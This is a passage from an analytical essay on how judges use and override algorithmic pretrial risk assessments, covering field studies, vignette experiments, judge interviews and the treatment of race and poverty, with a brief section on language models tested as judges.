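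People released at random would be of average risk, however many were released, so their misconduct rate would be the same as if everyone were released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that rate at 14.7%. The rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%. They conclude that 69% of judges would have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing the same number of people at random.

They add that the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. That is true of the rate among released defendants, but total misconduct would rise. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13 of every 100 defendants. Releasing all 100 would raise that number to nearly 15.

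The claim about the lottery is much less certain than the claim about the algorithm, because the difference between 15.9% and 14.7% is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% figure (one percentage point). The next table shows both results under different methods or definitions of misconduct.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
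| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Line allowed to curve | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time of the shift | 97% | 41% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |

In every version, at least three quarters of judges do worse than the algorithm. The share who do worse than a lottery ranges from a fifth to more than nine tenths. Most judges beat the lottery on missed court dates. They do poorly mainly on arrests, which partly reflect where the police patrol.

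Cash bail complicates the results further. Of the people released against a recommendation of detention, 82% got out by paying it. The study counts these cases as lenient overrides, but some of the judges may have set an amount they expected to keep the person in jail. Likewise, some of the defendants counted as detained against the tool's advice may have been unable to pay. Angelova and colleagues follow earlier research in treating bail as a choice between release and detention, but where cash bail is common, the outcome also depends on how much money the defendant has. Some of the judges' apparent forecasting errors may therefore be wrong guesses about what a defendant could afford.

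These results need not conflict with those from Dane County, where the commissioner imposed fewer needless restrictions than the PSA would have alone, because the two studies compare different things. The Dane County study uses the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the commissioner's decisions. Angelova and colleagues remove any difference in strictness and compare only the rankings. A tool can therefore rank people better than a judge and still produce worse decisions if the cutoff in the local framework is in the wrong place.

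### What set the better judges apart

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, and they used its inputs, such as prior arrests and pending charges, in much the same way as their colleagues. The two groups differed in how they treated facts outside the algorithm. Among defendants with similar scores and records, the weaker judges were nine percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and the better judges were three points less likely, although such an address does little to predict misconduct. An accusation of violence against an adult does help to predict misconduct, and the better judges were more wary of defendants facing one. Aggravating factors noted by the pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim, also help to predict it, but the weaker judges were slightly more likely to release defendants with such a note, while the better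 judges were not.

The groups also reacted differently to alarming news. Sometimes a judge handles the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. That case has no bearing on the risk posed by Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief, if he comes before the same judge the next day. Yet over the next four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points before returning to normal. Most of the extra detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing, and the misconduct rate among released defendants barely changed. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

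Weaker judges accounted for this reaction. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate did not fall. The difference between the groups just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.064).

Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what they consider when setting cash bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race. In court, they set cash bail less often and more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, part of these judges' success may come from the conditions they set rather than from better forecasts.

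These findings are tentative because they cover only 62 judges. Ten per cent is about six judges, with a margin of error from none to about thirteen. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably. To compare behaviour, Angelova and colleagues counted judges as better performers unless there was at least a 90% probability, based on the data, that they did worse than the algorithm. This group is larger and more mixed, and it handled about a fifth of the cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence on what these judges do differently as suggestive.

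Some judges do seem to be more skilled than others, however. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers corrected for noise. But a court would struggle to pick out the good judges in advance. Experience, party, sex, race and a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the other characteristics.

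The facts in the report don't explain much of the gap either. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and their predictable use of those facts accounts for about one point of this. Such use explains almost none of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage. The researchers think the better judges made good use of other information, but it is unclear what that was, since judges mostly decided from the report. Perhaps they noticed details in the officer's notes and the charge that no coding can capture.

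### Overrides and race

Angelova and colleagues also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who would behave the same way if released. About two thirds of the judges had a wider racial gap than the algorithm would have had. Judges who predicted more accurately tended to have narrower gaps, so in this city greater accuracy did not come with less fairness.

In Kentucky, the recommendation itself seems to have widened the gap between Black and white defendants. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined 383,080 first bail decisions for male defendants from July 2009 to June 2013, the two years before and after the 2011 reform. Judges overrode the new default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. Differences in their charges and criminal records explained little of the change.

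At the low risk level, the racial gap widened mostly because judges differed in how they responded to the reform, and those in counties with a larger white population responded more. Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants and release 30% of them. The first county is 90% white and raises its release rate to 60%, while the second is half white and half Black and raises its rate to 40%. Across both counties, the release rate is now 53% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants, although neither county's judge treats the two groups differently. A legislature that lets judges decide how far to follow a statewide recommendation can create a racial gap this way without any judge intending it.

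At the moderate level, the gap remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. She suggests that judges may interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. A label as broad as "moderate" allows this. The data cannot show what the judges were thinking, and Albright calls the evidence suggestive, but it is consistent with the racial gap in New York's violent felony cases.

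### If judges followed the advice more often

If most overrides make decisions worse, judges who follow the advice more often should make better decisions. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who seldom do, in a RAND report titled *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. Fifteen per cent of judges followed such recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, area and previous occupation helped to predict compliance, but the factors the researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

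Judges with high compliance released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low compliance, but the defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where compliance was higher. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges with low compliance followed the advice more often, more defendants could be released and disparities would shrink, with no effect on public safety.

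The finding on reoffending agrees with the mid-Atlantic study, in which judges with higher release rates did not have higher misconduct rates. The conclusion goes further by assuming that reluctant judges would get the same results as willing ones if they followed the advice more often. They may not if they follow it in different cases or set different conditions for the people they release. The conclusion also covers only advice to release. Following detention advice more often would put more people in jail, and RAND's comparison gives no reason to expect that to improve safety.

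### Two ways to read a high override rate

Many people take frequent overrides as a sign that the advice has no effect. The research director of a Kentucky policy centre told The Intercept that the state's risk assessment was "often disregarded". Anwar and colleagues say that tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention because judges often ignore them.

An override rate, however, doesn't measure how much the advice changes judges' decisions, because it leaves out what they would have decided without it. Suppose a tool recommends release for 90 defendants, and a judge would release 30 of them without the advice but releases 40 with it. The judge has overridden 50 of the 90 recommendations, or 56%, but the advice has still increased releases by a third. A low override rate can also mislead. In Linn County, for example, judges might have made most of the same decisions without the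 advice.

Kentucky judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to release, but Albright still found that the advice had a clear effect on defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. An average over all defendants hides much of this effect because it includes many people whom judges would have released or restricted regardless of the advice.

The mid-Atlantic city shows the same pattern. Judges released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining, yet the release rate dropped by 14 percentage points at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Part of the drop may be due to the score itself, which rose from 5 to 6 at the same point.

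The influence of advice may also depend on how exposed to blame the judge feels. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and that they went back to normal soon after. Pretrial misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Judges may be using the advice as protection from blame, or they may jail more high-risk people before an election whatever the tool recommends.

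The second reading is therefore better supported where researchers could compare decisions with and without a recommendation. The effects are modest, though, and a decision that moves toward the advice improves only if the advice was better than the judge's first choice. In New York, neither reading can be ruled out, because Goh and colleagues had no comparison group of judges without the tool. The city's records might still allow a comparison. The Release Assessment scores each person from 0 to 25, and its recommendation changes at fixed cutoffs. Researchers could compare people just above and just below a cutoff, as Albright did in Kentucky, to see how many of the judges' decisions change with the advice.

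## Experiments with written cases

In vignette experiments, researchers give people short written descriptions of defendants and decide who also sees a risk score. This lets them compare decisions about the same case with and without advice, whereas court records show only one or the other. Researchers can also ask people how risky they think the defendant is, which court records don't show.

### Language models as judges and assistants

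The newest experiments have language models decide cases instead of advising judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent however sympathetic the defendant seemed, as law students had done, while sympathy influenced the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up using a different case, found that the model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for judges.

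*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares several models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, but a model that always gave middling sentences would also do well, even if the judges' average was too harsh.

No judge in these experiments saw the model's answer before deciding. A field trial in Pakistan comes closer. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly gave some of 1,559 judges an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and trained some of those judges to use it. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the prompts asked the tool for the best decision, or for legal reasoning or an opinion with little input from the judge. Training reduced the share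 of inappropriate requests. These were working judges under heavy pressure, in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The trial did not test bail scores, and the best experiments on those are older.

### Better with advice, but worse than the tool

In June 2018, Green and Chen paid 554 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to predict pretrial misconduct (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). Each participant read descriptions of 25 real felony defendants from a pool of 500 and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of ten percentage points. Courts had released all 500, so the researchers knew how each defendant had behaved before trial. Some participants also saw predictions from a risk tool that was about as accurate as the PSA.

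Green and Chen scored each prediction as

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for misconduct and 0 for none. A prediction of 30% therefore earns 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if not. For the false positive rate, they counted predictions against a cut-off of 50%.

| Who predicted | Average score | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
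| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants could have matched the tool by copying its predictions, but 64% of those who saw them scored lower than the tool. About 30% of the released defendants in the full dataset committed misconduct. If the rate was the same among the 500 defendants, someone who predicted a 30% chance of misconduct for every defendant would have scored about 0.79, slightly higher than participants with the tool.

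To see how far the tool moved people, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the predictions about each defendant:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *r* is the tool's prediction, *c* the average prediction of participants who did not see it, and *t* the average of those who did. If people without the tool say 40%, the tool says 50% and people with the tool say 46%, its influence is 0.6.

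When the tool's prediction was lower than the participants' own, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, the influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also went above the tool's prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Much of this second difference came from their reaction to prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Black defendants had more of these, and the tool had already counted them. New York's judges gave extra weight to criminal records in the same way.

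Seeing the tool's advice still improved predictions, closing nearly 60% of the gap in average score between unaided participants and the tool for both Black and white defendants. The remaining errors differed in direction between the two groups.

### Changing an answer already given

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 American participants, most of whom reported jury experience, read 50 cases from Broward County, Florida, where judges use a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. They first predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years, then saw the prediction of a program similar to COMPAS and answered again. The researchers told them that the program was right 68% of the time.

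After seeing the program's advice, participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. The 7.6% understates the advice's influence, because participants had already agreed with the program 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 77%, which means the advice removed about a fifth of the disagreements. The rise in Dane County's courtroom was similar, from 70% to 76%.

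Of the changed answers, 260 moved toward predicting no new crime and 130 toward predicting one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that lenient advice had the stronger effect. The difference could also arise because participants started out more pessimistic than the program, so most of its corrections were lenient. Before the advice, participants had predicted a crime when the program predicted none 1,149 times, and the reverse only 309 times. The advice removed 18% of the first kind of disagreement and 26% of the second, so participants were, if anything, more willing to accept a prediction of crime.

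Participants did not follow the advice more when they were told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when they were paid for correct answers. They did follow it more when they were paid to do so. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

Another option is to give advice less often. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a program to give advice only when the tool was likely to improve on the person's first estimate. In an experiment with 1,096 participants, people accepted 74% of this selective advice, compared with 31% when they got advice on every defendant. Their average score, by the same formula as above, was 0.781, compared with 0.770.

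False positives fell from 38% to 23%, but false negatives rose from 42% to 51%, so whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A person may not notice that the machine is wrong, or may follow it despite contrary evidence. The opposite is algorithm aversion, or distrust of algorithms, in which people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's.

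Participants in these experiments mostly gave good advice too little weight. They may prefer their own opinion to anyone's advice, whether or not they distrust algorithms. A better test of distrust is to vary only the apparent source of the advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which advice had much less effect when people thought it was statistical than when they thought it came from a person. What people say about algorithms is a poorer guide to how they respond to the advice. In two mock-trial studies reported in Fine's *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (2021), participants objected to machine-learning risk scores, but the scores' origin did not change the punishments they chose.

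There are also signs of automation bias. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people made an estimate, saw the tool's prediction and could then revise. In 36% of cases, the first estimate was closer to the outcome than the tool's prediction, and in about a third of those cases the person's final estimate was worse than the first. Some of these worse revisions reflect chance rather than poor checking. If the tool predicts a 30% risk and a person estimates 10%, the person looks more accurate whenever the defendant complies with the terms of release, even if 30% was the right estimate.

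The same person can follow bad advice and reject good advice, because people are poor at telling the two apart. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the 25 defendants they assessed. The more confident participants were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

### Warnings about the tool's limits

Since *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's courts have had to attach written warnings to COMPAS scores at sentencing. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Using plainer wording or adding that the predictions were not very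 accurate made no difference.

Participants followed the advice less often only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Even then, they became less willing to follow it in the cases where it was closer to the truth. A useful warning would have to help people spot the tool's mistakes, which a general statement that the tool makes mistakes cannot do.

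### Lay people with tidy files

Lay participants are cheap to recruit, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also chose them because judges differ in their experience of risk tools and their local attitudes to bail, which could blur a comparison. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that crowdworkers do not represent experts and that many of these experiments ask only for predictions, not decisions. Green and Chen (2021) argue, however, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, that judges share many of lay people's biases and that participants in earlier experiments behaved much like judges using real tools.

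The case files are a bigger problem when studying whether judges should override a score. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants saw the tool's five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender. They couldn't read an officer's notes or see the defendant in person, so they had almost nothing useful to add. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better judges seemed to do better because they used information the algorithm didn't. An experiment without such information can show people misusing a score, but it gives them little chance to correct one.

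Participants also face no blame when a defendant they would have released commits a crime. If Albright is right that recommendations work partly by shifting blame, these experiments leave out one of the main ways advice changes decisions. Participants don't have a caseload either, and a judge with forty files to finish by lunch might rely on the score much more, or not read it.

### Judges and poorer defendants

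In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) had 340 judges with sentencing experience each sentence one defendant for a drug offence. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether his file included a risk assessment. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chances that judges would send the defendant to jail or prison.

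| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The assessment turned a 14-point advantage for the poorer man into a 17-point disadvantage. It barely changed the overall rate of incarceration, assuming half the judges saw each defendant, so a study of average severity would have missed the reversal. With about 85 judges in each group, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so the reversal is much more certain than its size.

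Skeem and colleagues think the assessment led judges to see poverty as a sign of future crime rather than a partial excuse for the crime. They chose a case in which probation and incarceration were both plausible, the kind in which a defendant's circumstances are most likely to sway a judge. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom. It may also be weaker at bail, where judges are not supposed to weigh blame for the alleged crime.

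### A change in what risk is worth

The assessment may have made judges think the poorer man was more dangerous, or made them care more about danger. In the threshold formula, the first effect would change *p*, and the second would change *L*, the relative harm of a needless restriction. Green and Chen designed their 2021 experiment to distinguish these effects.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 lay people, of whom 1,040 handled bail cases. A quarter of the participants estimated risk and the rest chose between release and detention, because asking one person to do both would have drawn attention to risk. Some people in each group saw a tool's prediction, without a recommendation. Green and Chen took the average estimate for each defendant, with or without the tool, as the risk that the people deciding had in mind.

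Let *r* be this perceived risk in tens of percentage points. The fitted log-odds of detention, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds, were

−2.74 + 0.60*r* without the tool, and

−3.88 + 0.87*r* with it.

Converting these into probabilities shows how people treated defendants they thought were equally risky. The middle row uses the risk assumed earlier for Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief.

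| Perceived risk | Detained without the tool | Detained with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

The tool made participants more lenient toward people they thought fairly safe and harsher toward people they thought dangerous. In Green and Chen's simulations, this change alone reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the racial gap grew by 1.9 points. Green and Chen object that a tool could shift public policy like this without any democratic decision. A legislature that wants detention to depend more closely on risk might welcome the shift, but it should at least know that adopting the tool could cause it.

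Part of the effect could come from the study's method. If the tool makes people's risk estimates more alike, the average becomes a better guide to each person's own estimate, and decisions will seem to follow risk more closely even if nobody's priorities have changed. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the tool made people more confident in their estimates.

A parallel experiment on government home-improvement loans is harder to explain this way. The tool lowered the average estimated risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants rejected 22.1% of applicants without it and 23.1% with it. They may have become more cautious, as Green and Chen conclude, or they may have been rejecting roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants regardless of how high the estimates were.

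Participants did not seem to notice any change in themselves. In both experiments, people who had seen the tool expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than people who had not. Judges might be just as unaware of such a shift, and then asking them would not reveal it.

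## How judges use scores in daily practice

Judges may not detect every influence on their decisions, but they can describe how they use a risk score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023. They worked in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States, and made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of proceedings in the Midwestern court. Esthappan doesn't report how many hearings this included, but people in the four courts most often said that a hearing lasts five minutes.

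Esthappan found that the same judge might rely on the score in one case and ignore it in the next, often for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. Esthappan had expected judges to either welcome the scores or dismiss them.

### Cases in which judges rely on the score

Judges often have almost no time to prepare. One told Esthappan that the reports arrive as the case is being called. In three of the four counties, a shortage of public defenders also left many defendants without a lawyer, so judges heard less about them.

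A judge whom the article calls Brown said that when he has time, he looks for what made a score high and decides whether he agrees with it. When he has rushed into court, he opens the file and goes straight to the number, which also gives him an idea of whether the prosecutor will ask for detention. He therefore relies on the score most when he has little time to check it. If other judges do the same, they could agree with a tool more often simply because their court got busier.

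Judge Williams found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, since scores in the middle only matched what she already expected. But she doubted the information used to produce them, some of which came from defendants.

Judge Miller advised judges to follow the tool for anyone "you're going to give" release on their own recognizance, because it draws on far more data than a judge's gut feeling. Taken literally, this means the judge has already chosen release before consulting the tool, so the tool changes nothing. For other defendants, Miller advised staying close to the recommendation but departing from it when it doesn't match what the judge sees.

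### Cases in which they set it aside

Judges most often reported departing from a score when they thought it overstated or understated the risk. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old defendant charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. A long criminal record had led to a high score, and she rejected the resulting recommendation of electronic monitoring or the strictest release conditions. Other judges distrusted high scores that rested on old convictions. Williams worried about points for unemployment or not finishing school, because some groups are more likely to get them without being more dangerous. The PSA does not count education or employment, but the tools in three of these four courts counted at least one of them.

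Garcia also said in her interview that she rejected scores she thought were too low, especially in cases involving guns with extended magazines. Several months later, Esthappan watched her do this in one case. Garcia had just decided six cases in half an hour, using a standard script. The seventh defendant had a low score but faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine. Garcia interrupted the public defender's argument for release and ordered detention, saying that the charge outweighed the score.

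Most of the judges Esthappan interviewed thought it acceptable to depart from a score when the charge was serious. New York's records show a similar pattern but not the reasons for it. In the interviews, some judges said the scores left out relevant facts, such as weapons, victims and juvenile records. Esthappan also found that many judges used their own moral views about particular charges to decide when a score deserved attention, although courts had adopted the tools partly to reduce the role of such views.

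Judges' trust also depended on who had prepared the score. Judges in the Southern county, who barely knew their pretrial officers, were more sceptical of the scores than judges who worked closely with theirs. Making the tool more accurate would not remove this doubt.

### A public reason for the decision

In the Midwestern court, judges usually opened a hearing by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they departed from it, they said they did so "despite" the score and commented briefly on the case. The announcement therefore did not mean that the score would affect the outcome.

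Judge Hall spoke openly about using scores to share responsibility for unpopular decisions. If a victim wants the defendant locked up, he may explain that the law and the risk assessment guide the court, and then set terms the victim won't like. His account directly supports the idea that advice works partly by reducing blame, but he was describing his own habits, and nobody measured how often he would have decided differently without a score.

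Judges thought about how others would see their decisions. In the Southern and Western counties, they had to stand for re-election. Those in the South spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. Judge Anderson said she could face protesters on her lawn and accusations of racism online, which judicial ethics would prevent her from answering.

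Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but the individual cases in the article are more mixed. Hall cited the score to justify an outcome more lenient than the victim wanted. Garcia was more lenient than the tool in the crack case and harsher in the gun case. The interviews are good evidence that judges use scores to justify their decisions, but weaker evidence that they do so mainly to justify punitive ones.

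### Advice that judges never noticed

Judges can also ignore a tool without deciding to. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a tool the state introduced in July 2020 for sentencing, not bail. It calculates a score from 0 to 18 from facts such as age, gender and prior convictions, but judges don't see the score. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a background report. Otherwise, it shows "NA". An earlier version showed the score, but the state's sentencing commission removed the most controversial features after receiving more than 100 public submissions, nearly all hostile.

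Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. One didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

Most of these judges did not oppose statistics, and a narrow majority supported risk tools at some stage of a criminal case. But this tool was meant to change how they ordered background reports, and they saw no reason to change. Some ordered reports for every trial case, while others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to leave someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so." The commission's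 own figures support these accounts, as judges' use of the reports did not change after the tool was introduced.

In the bail hearings that Esthappan studied, by contrast, a pretrial officer presented the score in court and the lawyers could argue about it. Two equally accurate tools could have quite different effects if judges in one court are told the score at every hearing and judges in another see it as two words on a crowded form.

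### Working around the score

Some court staff avoid scores more deliberately. The sociologist Angèle Christin studied three American criminal courts and one French one, alongside newsrooms where managers had introduced reader-tracking software. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports that she found staff in both settings using similar strategies to limit algorithms' effect on their work. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk tools. Many court staff doubted the reliability of those built by for-profit companies, and a former prosecutor told her that the output was "only as good as the input."

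Pruss links Christin's findings to a study of Los Angeles police by Sarah Brayne. In both settings, people feared that managers would use the technology to monitor them and limit their discretion. They responded by stalling or by manipulating the data until the system was useless. Pruss found less of this fear in Pennsylvania, where nobody used the tool to monitor judges, although one judge said voters had elected "a judge, not a robot".

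Staff can also influence a score before the judge sees it. Esthappan cites research showing that court officers sometimes adjust a tool's inputs to get a result closer to their own opinion. Under Kentucky's 2011 tool, an officer could have moved Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief, from moderate to high risk by making little effort to verify his address and means of support. If the judge then set cash bail, the records would show a judge acting in line with the tool, even though the officer had largely determined the result. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, describes officers also overriding the tool's recommendation themselves. Researchers who study only what judges do with the advice can miss both practices.

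### Lawyers who argue from the score

New Jersey's prosecutors receive a preliminary risk assessment before any detention hearing. The assessment helps them recommend whether the police should release a defendant with a summons to appear in court or hold them on a warrant. The score can therefore influence who spends time in jail, and whom a judge considers detaining, before the judge has seen it.

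At the hearing, lawyers use the score in whatever way helps their side. *Dismantling the Master's Algorithm* (Robson, 2024) draws on courtroom observation and interviews with New Jersey lawyers. Some lawyers opposed the tool, while others thought it better than the old cash bail system. But a lawyer who rejected it outright would lose credibility with the court, so even opponents argued on its terms. Sometimes the same lawyer called the PSA accurate for one client and inaccurate for another on the same day.

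In Martin's case, the defence could point out that his new-arrest score would be lower if he were a year older, and that three of his points come from an unproven charge. It could add that he has stable housing, which the PSA doesn't count. The prosecutor could reply that 5 out of 6 is high and that the score leaves out any juvenile record or out-of-state convictions, though the prosecutor would have to find and present that evidence. Even if the judge then orders frequent check-ins without mentioning the score, the score will have shaped most of the arguments the judge heard.

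Lawyers also object on procedural grounds, for example that the other side did not hand over the score in time. In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that, apart from certain very serious crimes, the charge alone cannot justify detention. Defence lawyers cite this ruling when a recommendation against release depends on the charge.

Lawyers' arguments matter most when the scores and the recommendation conflict, as when a defendant has low scores but faces a charge that automatically leads to "No Release Recommended". *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024) examined more than 560 New Jersey cases and found that judges relied on the lawyers' arguments to resolve these conflicts. In the rare cases where lawyers did not make the usual arguments, judges were less likely to decide in the expected way. Those cases may have been unusual in other ways, so they are only modest evidence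 that the arguments caused the difference.

Lawyers know which judges nearly always follow the tool and which usually ignore it. Some use a three-day postponement, meant for preparing the case, to try to get a different judge. Others appeal repeatedly against the same judge. They rarely win, and one lawyer said it could take six to eight appeals before the higher court agreed. But lawyers told Robson that judges hate appeals and sometimes change their approach to avoid more. The pressure on these judges comes from a higher court rather than from voters or the press. This account comes from the lawyers because New Jersey's judiciary refused to let Robson interview judges or see their training materials.

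### Stated reasons and recorded decisions

Judges are hard to recruit for this kind of research. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* reports a national survey of 146 people who work in criminal courts, of whom only 8.3%, or about twelve, were judges. Pruss approached 86 judges to get her 15, and some declined because they didn't know about the tool. The judges in her sample were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which strengthens her finding that judges ignored this one.

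Interviews can reveal reasons and routines that researchers wouldn't think to look for in court data, such as Brown's habit of going straight to the number. They are much less reliable on how often something happens, or on whether the reason a judge gives was the one that determined the decision. Nine of Pruss's judges said judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

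Surveys have the same difficulty. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the override rates in Kentucky and in New York's felony cases. But the survey covered other courts, so it doesn't prove that anyone misreported. A judge who follows the tool in most minor cases and few serious ones could also honestly answer "often".

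Court records provide a check on these accounts. In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) used administrative data from a large Florida county that had adopted a pretrial tool. They found little evidence that people spent less time in jail or that more defendants were released without paying. Judges frequently set harsher conditions than the tool recommended, often including a financial one, particularly for Black and Latino defendants. This fits Esthappan's claim about severity better than the interview cases do, although the records cannot show whether judges mentioned the scores when explaining their decisions.

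In the Florida county, judges' use of discretion was also associated with more pretrial misconduct. The judges may have been making poor forecasts, or the harsher terms may have made defendants' lives less stable. Judges may also have correctly recognised some defendants as riskier than their scores suggested, and those defendants may have done worse even under stricter terms. Copp and colleagues recommend that communities agree on what they expect from pretrial decisions before adopting a tool, including when a financial condition is justified. Without such agreement, judges in the Florida county could treat cash bail for a low-risk defendant as a reasonable use of discretion, while the tool's supporters saw it as the practice they had meant to end.

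## Statistical error and moral objection as two kinds of bias

Judges in the Florida county and supporters of its tool could have agreed on every defendant's risk and still disagreed about cash bail. Other disputes about bias are factual, and court records can settle them.

Suppose a judge restricts anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 50%. The judge believes that defendants with an out-of-state address have a risk of 60%, when the true figure is 30%. The judge restricts all of them, but would release them if the forecast were right, even with the same view of what bail is for. This is statistical bias, and a tool with accurate figures can correct it. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have made a milder version of this mistake.

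Tools can have the same fault. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites early findings that the scores of a federal tool for people already convicted were calibrated by race but not by gender, so the same score meant a different risk for men and women.

Mayson (2019) points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* that some people call a procedure biased only if it is statistically unsound, while others also call it biased if it affects racial groups differently in a morally troubling way, even when it is equally accurate for each group. The second complaint is about normative bias, a fault in what a decision aims at, counts or weighs. A rough test is whether the complaint would remain if every forecast were perfectly calibrated. If it would, outcome records alone cannot settle it.

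### Two judges who agree about the risk

Two judges accept that Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief, has a 40% risk of misconduct if released. Judge A thinks a needless restriction is as bad as releasing someone who then commits misconduct, while Judge B thinks the restriction is half as bad.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
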